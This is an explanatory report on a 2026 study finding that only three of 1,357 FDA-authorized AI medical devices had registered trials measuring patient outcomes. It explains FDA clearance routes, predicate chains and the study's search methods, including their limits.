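# The August 2026 finding that three of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI medical devices were tested on patient outcomes

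## What the study reported and the terms needed to read it

By 5 December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medical devices companies may sell in the country, had authorized 1,357 devices that use artificial intelligence (AI). Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched public records for trials of each one. They could link 34 devices, or 2.5 percent, to a trial in a public registry. They found results on the registry for 12 of the 34 and a peer-reviewed paper for 12 (a device can belong to both groups). Only three devices, 0.2 percent of the total, had a trial whose main measurement was a patient-centered outcome, a category that includes death, major illness, hospital readmission, daily functioning and quality of life.

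The journal PLOS Digital Health published the article as a review on 19 August 2026. The lead author, Rawan Abulibdeh, is a postdoctoral research fellow at University Health Network in Toronto. The other five authors are Sebastián Andrés Cajas Ordóñez, Leo Anthony Celi, Rahul Gorijavolu, Nura Izath and Torleif Markussen Lunde. The group's affiliations include MIT, Harvard, Johns Hopkins, Mbarara University of Science and Technology in Uganda and the University of Bergen in Norway.

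The study is a self-described "regulatory evidence census". It counts the devices that had public evidence of a certain kind and describes how the underlying studies were designed. It is not a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials to estimate how much a treatment helps, and it does not grade the trials for bias. It therefore contains no estimate of whether AI devices are good or bad for patients. The three devices were counted because they had been tested on patient outcomes, regardless of the results.

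### What the devices do

A typical AI-enabled device takes in an image or a signal that a hospital already records and returns a mark, an alert or a number. Genius AI Detection 2.0, from the American company Hologic, analyzes three-dimensional mammograms. It outlines each spot that looks suspicious, gives it a confidence score, and also scores the whole exam. Under the terms of its 2025 FDA clearance, the doctor sees these marks while reading the exam and confirms or dismisses them.

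Other software changes the order in which doctors work. According to the FDA's 2018 announcement of the product, Viz.AI Contact analyzes CT scans of the brain and texts a specialist if it detects a suspected blockage in a large blood vessel, a common cause of stroke. The alert is meant only to move the scan up the queue. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, the FDA stressed that such programs do not diagnose patients or remove scans from the queue, and that a scan without a flag may still show a blockage. The FDA sent the letter because reports from everyday use suggested that some providers did not know this.

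Many of the devices measure organs. Caption Interpretation AutoEF, for example, estimates the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. According to Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA records, the software automatically selects suitable ultrasound clips, calculates the percentage and sends it to the clinician with an indication of confidence in the estimate.

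Other devices estimate a risk. Tempus ECG-AF analyzes an ordinary electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, from a patient aged 65 or over who has no record of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It reports whether the patient has an increased risk of developing the condition within 12 months. The maker, Tempus, tells doctors to consider follow-up after a positive result, but not to start blood thinners because of it. A negative result does not rule the condition out.

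The FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, also includes whole machines, such as Hyperfine's Swoop portable MRI scanner and Canon's Vantage scanners with their image-reconstruction unit. An outcome trial is a more obvious thing to ask of an atrial fibrillation alert than of a scanner that produces its images in a new way, but each counts as one device in the total of 1,357.

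Radiology accounts for 78 percent of the devices, cardiovascular medicine for 9 percent and neurology for 5 percent. The trials fall quite differently, as the counts by Abulibdeh and colleagues show:

| Specialty | Share with a registered trial | Devices with a trial | All devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller specialties combined | 14.8% | 13 | 88 |
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 | 62 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 | 126 |
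| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 | 1,059 |
| Anesthesiology | 0% | 0 | 22 |

Outside radiology, 31 of 298 devices, or about one in ten, had a registered trial. That is still few, but it is about four times the overall rate, so how one interprets the headline percentage depends heavily on one's view of radiology software. The paper advises caution with these comparisons because several rows rest on a handful of trials.

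As of its 4 September 2026 update, the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries, 76 percent of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

### Accuracy and study design

Makers usually describe a diagnostic device's performance with two figures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test detects. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who correctly test negative. Hologic reports that doctors reading mammograms caught 75.9 percent of cancers with its Genius software and 66.8 percent without it, so sensitivity rose by about nine percentage points. But they also recalled 25.8 percent of the women who had no cancer when they used the software, compared with 23.4 percent when they didn't, so specificity fell from 76.6 to 74.2 percent.

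The gain in sensitivity applies only to women with cancer, while the loss in specificity applies to the much larger group without it. Suppose, for illustration, that five in every 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer and that the same differences hold there. With sensitivity nine points higher, the clinic would find one extra cancer in roughly every 2,200 women screened. With the lower specificity, it would also call back about 24 extra healthy women in every 1,000, or more than 50 for each extra cancer found. Real clinics recall far fewer women than the doctors in this test did, so the ratio only illustrates why neither figure means much alone.

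This kind of software often produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it flags a case. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Researchers can avoid this choice by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

One way study designs differ is in when the data are collected. A retrospective study uses records that already exist, while a prospective study enrolls people first and collects data from then on. According to Innolitics, Tempus ECG-AF reached the market in June 2024 on a retrospective study. Researchers ran the software on past ECG recordings from three sites and calculated its sensitivity and specificity for atrial fibrillation within 12 months. A prospective version would enroll patients, analyze their new ECGs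 and wait a year. The retrospective approach is much quicker because the year has already passed, but the doctors who treated those patients never saw the software's result, so the study cannot show what they would have done with it.

Studies also differ in who decides what care each person receives. In an observational study, the investigator does not assign participants to particular interventions, according to the Clinical Trials Toolkit. A researcher might compare stroke rates at hospitals that bought an ECG program with rates at hospitals that did not. If the buyers do better, the program may be the reason, or the buyers may be richer hospitals. In an interventional study, the protocol, or written research plan, assigns participants to groups, according to the entry in UNC's *Clinical trial*. A randomized trial is an interventional study that makes these assignments by chance. In a randomized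 trial of the ECG program, a computer would randomly choose which patients' doctors see the program's result, and the researchers would then count strokes in both groups. Because only chance separated the groups, a difference too large to be luck would be evidence that the program caused it.

*ClinicalTrials.gov Glossary Terms* (2023) defines "clinical trial" as another name for an interventional study. Abulibdeh and colleagues use the word more loosely. Of their 34 registered trials, 62 percent (about 21) were observational, which leaves about 13 that meet the glossary's definition. Their abstract also describes all 34 as prospective, but their detailed breakdown has 30 prospective and four retrospective. A likely explanation is that their entry rule concerned registration, since a sponsor can register a study before starting it and still plan to analyze old data.

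Trial registration means entering a study in a public database, which in the United States is normally ClinicalTrials.gov. Each study there gets an identifier beginning with NCT. Registration lets outsiders learn of a study even if its results never appear. Of the 34 devices in the census, 22 had no results on the registry, and without registration the studies of some of these devices might have left no public trace.

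The same registry's glossary defines an outcome measure as a measurement that researchers plan in the protocol to determine an intervention's effect. The primary endpoint is the main outcome measure. It can be narrow, as in Hologic's 2025 application to use Genius AI Detection 2.0 with a newer mammography machine. Hologic ran the software on images of 1,475 women, 200 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. The primary endpoint was that the AUC on the new machine's images should be no more than 5 percent worse than on the old machine's. The difference was −0.0017, which is close to zero, and the FDA cleared the device. This was a sensible test of whether the software still worked on new hardware, but it did not measure survival, treatment or complications.

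Like Hologic's test, 28 of the 34 registered trials used diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, a measure that stands in for a patient's health, as the primary endpoint. Three trials measured the process of care, such as workflow efficiency. The remaining three, which are the ones in the headline, measured patient outcomes.

### Not found, not done and not effective

Finding three devices that were tested on patient outcomes does not show that only three were tested. The article's title implies the stronger claim with the words "actually tested", and news coverage repeated it. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) opens by stating that only three of the devices "have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness". TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) makes the same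 claim in its headline. A hurried reader may even conclude that the other 1,354 devices do not work, which the finding does not show either.

Abulibdeh and colleagues found no public outcome trial for those 1,354 devices, but outcome trials could still exist. They acknowledge that their method can miss studies that companies keep private and that they did not search systematically for published studies that nobody registered. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the FDA's files either, because the public summaries that the FDA links from its list leave out most of what a company may submit in an application.

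Still, not finding a trial is some evidence that nobody has run one. A company with a trial showing that its product saves lives has a strong commercial reason to publicize it, so it seems unlikely that there are many unpublicized favorable outcome trials. Companies have less reason to publish trials that went badly, so failing to find those is weaker evidence that they don't exist. In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

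Concluding that a device does not help patients requires a trial that looked for a benefit, was large enough to detect one, and found none. Where nobody has run a trial, the device may help, do harm or make no difference. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) is more careful than most of the coverage and states that the findings do not show the other devices to be unsafe or ineffective. The findings also do not prove that the FDA neglected its job. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that the agency requires manufacturers to report problems and does not make all of its monitoring public. They object that doctors, hospitals and patients cannot check for themselves whether a device improves care.

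A hospital choosing between two stroke alerts, neither with a public outcome trial, has no grounds for telling its doctors that the alerts are useless, but it also has no public trial to cite if a patient asks whether the alert makes recovery more likely. If one alert did have an outcome trial, the hospital would still need to read the result, because the census counts a device as evaluated whether or not its patients did better.

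## What FDA authorization requires of an AI device

The law requires "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" but does not specifically require an outcome trial, so the FDA can authorize a stroke alert without one. The amount of evidence needed depends on the device's risk class and on whether a similar product is already on sale.

### Risk classes and routes to market

An FDA notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives the legal definitions of the three device classes. Class I devices need only general controls, which are rules for all devices, such as registering with the FDA and reporting serious problems. Class II devices need more, and the FDA knows enough about each type to write special controls, which are extra requirements for every device of that type. Class III devices are those that the FDA lacks the information to manage through these controls and that also support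 life, matter substantially for preventing harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

A device can also be in class III because it is new. According to the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an FDA order on software that measures medical images, any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, however small its risk. To move it out of class III, the maker can file a 510(k) if a comparable device is already legally on sale without premarket approval (PMA). The 510(k) compares the new device with the existing one, called the predicate. If there is no such device, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to put the new type of device in class I or II. A device that stays in class III needs a PMA.

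| Route | What the maker must show | Usual evidence for AI software | What the FDA publishes | Share of 691 AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | Bench tests and accuracy on stored images, sometimes a study of readers | Database entry, clearance letter and usually a summary by the maker | 96.7% |
| De Novo | That general or special controls give reasonable assurance for the new type | Similar tests, without a predicate to compare with | Classification order and FDA decision summary | 2.9% |
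| PMA | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the device itself | Clinical studies of the device | Approval order and summary of safety and effectiveness data | 0.4% |

The shares come from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which covers every AI device authorized through July 2023. It lists 668 clearances through the 510(k) route, 20 De Novo grants and three PMAs. It also lists all 691 devices as class II, which is odd because PMA is normally the route for class III devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not systematically record the route of each of their 1,357 devices, though they report that the vast majority used the 510(k).

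Most other medical devices also go through the 510(k). *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Shapiro's legal defense of the 510(k), put its share at about 98 percent of all devices that need premarket review. The FDA has also moved some AI products out of the PMA route. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* reported that in January 2020 the agency moved into class II certain software that detects breast cancer, lung nodules and tooth decay on X-ray images.

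### How the FDA judges substantial equivalence

The main guide to the comparison is the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). A chart from the Digital Medicine Society, DiMe's *510k Decision Making Flowchart*, puts the reviewer's questions in order:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they are not equivalent.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as design, materials and energy source? If so, they are equivalent.
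4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the devices are not equivalent.
5. If they don't, are the maker's test methods acceptable, and do the data show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate?

Two companies seldom have the same algorithm, so an AI device often reaches the last question. A new algorithm is not necessarily an obstacle at question 4. A neural network and an older, hand-written program may look for lung nodules in entirely different ways, but in both cases the reviewer wants to know how many nodules the software misses and how many false marks it adds.

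Question 2 leaves more room for judgment, because a maker can describe a use broadly ("alerts a specialist to an urgent scan") or narrowly ("alerts a specialist to a blocked artery in the brain"). Under the FDA's guidance *General/Specific Intended Use*, reviewers consider whether a more specific indication changes the intended diagnostic or therapeutic effect and how it affects safety and effectiveness. If they decide the intended use has changed, the maker can no longer rely on that predicate.

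### The usual tests of imaging software

Bench tests check whether a product meets its technical specifications. When Siemens changed the software on a family of PET/CT scanners, for example, it tested resolution, image quality and how accurately the PET and CT images lined up against limits set in advance. CorticoMetrics compared the results of its program THINQ with brain images that experts had labeled, and checked that repeat scans gave consistent results. Both examples come from the summaries that Lin and colleagues collected.

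A standalone test measures the algorithm's accuracy with no doctor involved. The company gathers stored scans, establishes which patients had the condition, runs the software and counts its correct and incorrect results. The test of StrokeSENS LVO, a stroke alert, used 400 scans, of which 217 showed a blocked large vessel. According to Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO*, sensitivity was 89.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) from 85.3 to 93.5 percent. Specificity was 87.4 percent. The software took an average of 45 seconds per scan.

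In a reader study, doctors interpret the same cases with and without the software, as they did in Hologic's mammography test. These studies make most sense for software meant to influence a diagnosis. Viz.AI did not run one for its stroke alert because, according to the public record quoted by Innolitics, the product had no diagnostic output "other than the notification".

A reader study comes closer to medical practice than a standalone test because it can show whether an otherwise useful program confuses the doctors who use it. But when the readers work from old scans, their answers cannot affect anyone's care, so the study cannot measure the program's effect on patient outcomes.

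### One family of predicates

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the 510(k) route lets gaps in evidence pass down chains of predicates, many of which never had rigorous clinical testing. They contrast it with the De Novo route, where the maker has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Radiology triage software is a good test of this claim because all of these devices trace back to a single De Novo grant.

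That grant went to Viz.AI Contact on 13 February 2018. The company had tested its algorithm on 300 stored CT scans, comparing its results with those of two neuroradiologists. Innolitics gives a sensitivity of 87.8 percent and a specificity of 89.6 percent. In 44 cases that the software had correctly flagged, it would have notified a specialist after 7 minutes on average, compared with 59 minutes in ordinary care. This comparison excludes patients whose blockage the software missed, who would have had no early alert. The company also measured the time to notification, but a patient benefits only if earlier treatment follows.

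Less than six months later, the Israeli company Aidoc won 510(k) clearance for BriefCase, which flags suspected bleeding in the brain. Its predicate was Viz.AI's Contact, but Aidoc did its own testing. According to Innolitics, the company ran BriefCase on past records from medical centers, measured sensitivity and specificity, and compared the time to an alert with the time at which staff had opened the exam.

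In 2019 Aidoc added a version of BriefCase for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The earlier BriefCase could now serve as its predicate. The goal this time was 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. That December the FDA cleared a BriefCase for blocked vessels in the brain, the condition Contact was built to flag. Innolitics describes a blinded test on 383 past cases from three centers that again measured accuracy and time to notification.

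The claim is half right for this family. Each clearance rested on new data about the new product, so the evidence of accuracy did not weaken from one product to the next. Evidence about patient outcomes was missing throughout, beginning with the first device, which entered through a De Novo grant and so needed no predicate. The predicate system did not create that gap, though it gave nobody a reason to close it. The family also expanded from strokes to lung clots, and even an outcome trial showing that faster stroke alerts prevent disability would have revealed little about faster alerts for lung clots.

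One family of devices is not enough to draw conclusions about hundreds of others. About a third of the AI devices with 510(k) clearance descend from devices without AI, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite, and a predicate without AI may have no algorithm whose accuracy could be measured. Small losses could also build up over generations. If each new product only had to come within 0.05 of its predicate's AUC, a measure of overall accuracy, five successive products that each used the whole margin would lower Contact's 0.91 to 0.66, which is not far above chance. A fixed minimum like Aidoc's 80 percent goal prevents this decline because it does not depend on the predicate's performance.

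### What special controls add

Defenders of the present system can point out that a class II device has to meet its special controls whatever its predicate did. The 2026 order in the Federal Register shows how detailed these can be. It covers the type of software that began with Caption Interpretation AutoEF, which measures the heart's pumping. Every later product of the type must come with:

- a detailed description of the algorithm, its limitations and the data used to train it
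- test results on objective measures such as sensitivity, specificity or measurement error
- a test dataset that is independent of the training data and has enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each
- labeling that gives the results with confidence intervals and describes situations in which the software may fail.

This is a strong answer to the charge that a maker can simply rely on its predicate's evidence, but a weaker one on outcomes, because every performance measure the order gives as an example concerns the software's output. The FDA identified a risk that inaccurate output could lead to incomplete or suboptimal diagnosis or treatment. It manages that risk by checking accuracy and requiring clear labels, and does not require anyone to show that a more accurate ejection fraction leads to better treatment.

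The FDA could collect more information about patients without moving a device into class III, because the law's examples of special controls include performance standards, patient registries and surveillance after a product is on sale. The agency has also issued draft guidance, covering 510(k)s in general, on when clinical data may be necessary to show equivalence, though clinical data is a much wider category than outcome data.

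### The comparison with new drugs

The maker of a new drug has to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that in practice this usually means large randomized trials with a main endpoint chosen in advance. A company cannot get a new drug approved by showing that its chemistry resembles that of an older drug and that it binds to the same target equally well, but the 510(k) route allows a similar argument for devices.

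Still, the contrast with drugs and implantable devices is less sharp than the authors suggest when they write that these cannot be adopted "without proof of clinical impact". Drug companies often win approval with surrogate endpoints, and many blood pressure drugs reached the market because they lowered blood pressure. Some implants, including artificial hips, have come through the 510(k) route. But a drug trial differs from a test on 400 stored scans because, even with a surrogate endpoint, people take the drug and researchers see what happens to them, including harm that nobody expected.

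There is a reasonable case for treating AI devices differently from drugs. A drug acts directly on the body, while most imaging software informs a doctor who can overrule it. The benefit of finding a blocked artery sooner may also seem obvious. The strength of this case depends on what doctors do with the software's output.

The 510(k) route produces little outcome data because the maker has to match a predicate, and if the predicate has no outcome data, the maker has none to match. The maker can test accuracy on stored scans quickly and cheaply, while an outcome trial would take much longer and lead to the same clearance. A trial could also make clearance harder. If the maker wanted to advertise fewer deaths and the predicate's maker had claimed only faster alerts, the FDA might see a new intended use, and the maker would then have to defend the claim without a predicate.

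### Software that changes after authorization

A software company may want to update its algorithm every few months. Under the 510(k) regulation, reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *21 CFR 807 Subpart E*, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission with supporting data. If the company can describe such changes in advance, it can include them in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without another 510(k), as long as each one passes the tests in the plan.

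Caption Health asked the FDA to classify its ejection fraction software in September 2022, and the agency agreed in February 2023. This created a device type whose definition includes a plan for modifying the software. According to the 2026 order, the maker must document its planned modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their risks. The labeling must include a version history and explain how users will learn about changes. The FDA was particularly worried that an update might make the output less accurate and that users who didn't understand the changes might misuse the software.

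The FDA's online database shows whether a device has an authorized plan. The entry for the December 2019 version of BriefCase, for example, is marked "No".

These plans make updates safer and faster, but they complicate outcome research. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that a three-year trial may produce results for a version that no hospital still uses. The plan requires only that a new version meet its performance targets, so anyone applying an old trial to the new version has to assume that equal or better accuracy will have the same effect on patients.

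### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, AI imaging software still faces the same basic 510(k) test as before. The FDA declined a petition to relax it, which the Australian company Harrison.ai filed on 22 October 2025. The petition sought a partial exemption for four types of radiology software that detect disease, help diagnose it or flag urgent scans. Under the proposal, a company that already had one relevant clearance could have launched further products without filing a 510(k) for each. In return, according to the Federal Register notice, it would have had to monitor its products after launch, be open about how they work and train users. All existing special controls would have stayed in force.

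The first Trump administration had already proposed lifting 510(k) review for broad classes of AI imaging software in its last days, in January 2021. The Biden administration dropped the plan after radiologists' groups objected, as AuntMinnie reported in *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. One of those groups, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), also opposed the new petition. In its comments, RSNA accepted that the petition raised legitimate problems but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful.

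The FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the 180-day deadline after which it would have succeeded automatically under the law. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) summarizes the agency's 16-page response. Harrison.ai's case depended on the idea that a company with one clearance knows how to develop such software properly. The FDA replied, citing its own records, that over several years it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code for this kind of software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these companies already had an earlier authorization.

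The petition also depended on radiologists noticing when a changed product made mistakes. The FDA countered that in mammography, a doctor often cannot tell whether a suspicious mark is cancer without a biopsy, so the patient may have had an unnecessary procedure before anyone discovers the error. The agency recommended predetermined change control plans to companies that want to update their products faster.

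This reply is some evidence that 510(k) review catches real problems, at least with testing. It is also in slight tension with how predicates work. The FDA argued that methods suited to one condition may not suit another, yet in the triage family a product for one condition can serve as the predicate for a product for another. The agency can defend both positions because it asks for new accuracy data each time. If it had granted the exemption, whether those data were produced would have depended largely on the company.

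A final order confirmed on 17 September 2026 that all four types still need a 510(k), according to the Taiwanese news report *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026).

Other recent orders have placed AI software in class II, but most only write older decisions into the regulations. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two, one for software that analyzes capsule endoscopy images and one for software that predicts how tissue will respond to ablation. Both formalize decisions from December 2023. Another order made a substantive change by moving certain diagnostic aids for skin cancer down to class II, effective 24 April 2026, and the FDA expects more manufacturers to develop them as a result, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Downgrades Skin Cancer Gadgets to Speed Up Doctor Tools*. For generative AI, the FDA (2026) has so far published a discussion paper and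 asked for comments.

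## How the study linked devices to trials

The count of 34 devices with a registered trial came largely from a computer program that searched FDA web pages for trial numbers. Abulibdeh and colleagues assembled a list of devices, searched for trials and papers in three phases, and then had reviewers read the registry entry of every trial they found.

HeartSift, a hypothetical program, looks for signs of heart failure in an ECG. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route in 2022, and its maker has run a registered randomized trial with hospital readmission as the primary endpoint. The study was looking for devices like this, but it could still miss HeartSift at several steps in linking devices to trials.

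### The list of devices

The study combined two sources, the FDA's public list and AI Central, a catalogue kept by the Data Science Institute of the American College of Radiology. The FDA compiles its list mainly by searching for AI-related terms in devices' public summaries or classifications, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. HeartSift is listed if its summary mentions machine learning. If the summary mentions only a "proprietary algorithm", the FDA might not list it, and a radiology catalogue is unlikely to include an ECG program. If both sources omitted HeartSift, it would be missing from the 1,357 devices as well as from the 34.

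The FDA's list also runs a few months behind its decisions, because the agency waits for a device's summary to become public before adding it. The study's cutoff was 5 December 2025, but *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals* (Murphy) reports that the update published that week covered authorizations only from mid-July to the end of September. Lee and Youn (2026) downloaded the list the following March for *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* and counted 1,430 entries with decisions up to the end of 2025. So the study most likely covers what its two sources contained on 5 December, rather than every device authorized by then. The missing entries barely affect the percentages, since the share of devices with a trial would fall only from 2.5 to 2.4 percent if none of them had one.

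The study's reference list gives access dates of 29 July 2025 for the FDA list and ClinicalTrials.gov, and 29 August for AI Central. *FDA AI Search* (Kavishwar and Lotter, 2026) reports that the FDA list had only 1,247 devices that July, not 1,357, so the researchers presumably went back to it later. It isn't clear whether they also went back to ClinicalTrials.gov. If they didn't, they would have missed any results that companies posted there in the autumn.

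Next they removed duplicates by comparing makers, device names and FDA submission numbers. Lee and Youn found no repeated submission numbers on the FDA list, but each row is one authorization, and a product can have several. Hyperfine's Swoop scanner appears twice in May 2025 alone, and HeartFlow's FFRct appears in January 2016, August 2016 and December 2018. The study's total is close to the number of rows on the FDA list, so the authors probably removed devices that appeared in both sources and kept most of the repeat clearances.

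Counting each clearance as a separate device lowers the percentage of devices with a trial. If HeartSift received a second clearance in 2025 and only one of its two FDA pages cites the trial, the study would count two devices, one with a trial and one without. Counting products instead would give a smaller total and a somewhat higher share, but no more than about 6 percent. Lee and Youn traced their 1,430 entries to 576 manufacturers, so even if each manufacturer had only one product, the share would be 34 out of 576.

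### Three phases of searching

In the first phase, a program searched PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, for variants of each device's name and its maker's name combined with five outcome terms: mortality, morbidity, length of stay, readmission and complications. The search would find a HeartSift paper whose abstract named the product and mentioned readmissions, but would probably miss the same paper if the researchers had called the product "a deep learning model" throughout. The five terms also don't fully match the study's definition of a patient-centered outcome, which includes quality of life and daily functioning but not length of stay.

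Abulibdeh and colleagues do not report in the main text how many papers this search found or what they did with them. This omission matters because all three devices in the headline come from the group of 34, and a device could join that group only through a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov. An outcome paper without a registered trial apparently could not be counted. The first phase may have found no such papers, which would make the headline more convincing, or it may have found some that the eligibility rule excluded.

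In the second phase, a program found trials by scraping their NCT numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages. HeartSift stays in the analysis if its page cites the trial. A maker that ran a trial to support its application has good reason to cite it in the summary. But the maker writes the summary for the application, so if the HeartSift trial began a year after clearance, the 2022 summary cannot cite it.

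According to the methods section, the researchers reached ClinicalTrials.gov through links on the FDA's pages, though the abstract's phrase "linked searches of ClinicalTrials.gov" could suggest that they looked up each device there. A later HeartSift trial could therefore be easy to find in the registry under the product's name, and the study would still record HeartSift as having no trial.

The program could also miss a number that was there. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not get the full text of every summary page. A survey of intensive care software, *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, had a similar problem, so a person read any summary that its program could not process. Abulibdeh and colleagues mention manually reviewing the registrations they retrieved, but not the pages where the program found no number.

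It is also unclear whether the program searched the documents for De Novo and PMA devices. The authors include these devices in their total of 1,357 but name only 510(k) pages as a source of NCT numbers. The FDA publishes different documents for the other two routes, and Lin and colleagues used documents from all three in their earlier audit. If the program skipped the De Novo and PMA documents, it left out a small group of devices that are unusually likely to have clinical trials, since PMA normally requires clinical studies.

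Few devices were authorized outside the 510(k) route, which limits how much missed trials in that group could change the 2.5 percent figure. By June 2026 the FDA's list had 40 De Novo and 21 PMA entries out of 1,614, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lee and Youn's data, which end in December 2025, have 54 entries outside the 510(k) route. If all 54 had a registered trial that the study missed, the share of devices with a trial would still be about 6.5 percent. The count of three is more sensitive to missed trials, because three missed outcome trials would double it.

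The article's supplement, which has sections on the search strategy and regulatory routes, is the place to settle this. The article refers readers there for a detailed breakdown by route, which is hard to reconcile with its acknowledgment that the study did not systematically record every device's route.

In the third phase, the authors searched PubMed again, this time for the NCT numbers in the field that holds trial identifiers. This search is better than the first because the number stays the same however researchers describe the product. If the PubMed record of the HeartSift paper includes the number, the device counts as having a peer-reviewed publication. Otherwise, the device counts as having a trial but no paper.

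The researchers published their device list, the trial identifiers and the extracted data. A reader could search ClinicalTrials.gov for each device name and see how many more trials turn up.

### What the reviewers did

Reviewers with backgrounds in clinical research and engineering then read each trial's registry record. They had trained on the procedure and used a standard form to record the trial's size, participants, exclusions and type of developer. They filled gaps using papers or posted results where these existed. In the HeartSift record, they would find readmission as the primary endpoint and add the device to the patient-outcome group, even if the maker had never released a result.

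The paper's funnel diagram is slightly misleading because it puts the three devices with patient outcomes last, below those with posted results and those with papers. The accompanying text also describes the three as "reporting" such outcomes. But the reviewers classified trials by their primary endpoint, and a trial did not need results or a paper to be eligible, so the three devices may lack posted results, a paper, or both.

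The reviewers resolved disagreements by consensus, but the authors did not measure how often the reviewers disagreed. They explain that the variables were mostly objective facts, such as sample size, registration status and endpoint classification. This is convincing for the first two, which a reviewer can copy from the registry. Classifying an endpoint takes more judgment, because the reviewer has to decide whether a measurement directly reflects a patient's health or only stands in for it. Only three trials were classified as testing patient outcomes, so reclassifying one would change that count by a third.

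The reviewers knew which company had made each device. According to the paper, this was unavoidable because they had to record the sponsor. A second set of reviewers could have classified the endpoints without seeing the sponsor, but with so few trials this would probably have made little difference.

The researchers also did not score the trials with a risk-of-bias tool, a checklist for judging whether flaws in a study may have distorted its result. They explain that they wanted to describe which evidence exists and had no plan to combine the results into an estimate of benefit. That is reasonable for a census, but it means that a trial that lost track of half its patients would count as much as a careful one, so some of the 34 trials may be of little use to a hospital.

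### Results by specialty

Radiology is the only specialty where devices clearly had trials less often than in the others. Only 3 of its 1,059 devices had trials, but about 110 would have if the rate had matched that of the other specialties.

Cajas Ordóñez, one of the study's authors, told AuntMinnie in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that radiology has the thinnest prospective evidence of any major specialty. Anesthesiology has no trials, but its 22 devices are too few to conclude much from. If anesthesiology devices had trials at the same rate as cardiovascular devices, a group of 22 would still have none about one time in nine.

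Radiology devices probably have fewer registered studies partly because they are easy to test on old data. Hospitals keep their scans for years, so an imaging company can buy or borrow a few hundred and run its software on them. The maker of a new wearable sensor has no such archive and has to recruit people to wear it. A company that recruits patients is more likely to register its study, so the registry would contain fewer imaging studies even if radiology companies tested their products just as often.

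The specialties appear to follow the FDA's review panels, and Lee and Youn point out that a panel need not match the setting where doctors use a device. Viz.AI's stroke alert is classed under radiology, for instance, although its purpose is to alert a stroke specialist. The FDA puts OTS Hip and several spine surgery systems under neurology, and its anesthesiology devices include SnoreSounds and a Tyto Care program that detects abnormal lung sounds. An anesthesiologist can therefore learn very little about operating-room software from the specialty's count of zero.

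The 13 trials in the remaining specialties are even harder to interpret. Lee and Youn counted 17 panels on the FDA's list, so this one row combines 13 panels, including ophthalmology, pathology and dentistry. Their combined share is the highest in the study, but one or two panels could account for most of it.

### The 34 trials

The trials mostly tested whether software could detect or diagnose something, and companies sponsored nearly all of them.

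| Characteristic | Trials |
|---|---|
| **Clinical task** | |
| Diagnosis | 20 |
| Screening | 7 |
| Treatment guidance | 3 |
| Other | 4 |
| **Participants** | |
| Fewer than 100 | 9 |
| 100 to 500 | 16 |
| More than 500 | 9 |
| **Location** | |
| United States only | 23 |
| International | 10 |
| Unknown | 1 |
| **Developer** | |
| Industry | 32 |
| Academic | 1 |
| Partnership | 1 |
| **Subgroup analysis** | |
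| Reported | 9 |
| Not reported | 23 |
| Unclear | 2 |

The paper gives 34 as both the number of devices and the number of trials, which suggests one trial per device. A company can run several trials of one device, and one trial can cover several devices, but the main text does not explain how the study handled these cases.

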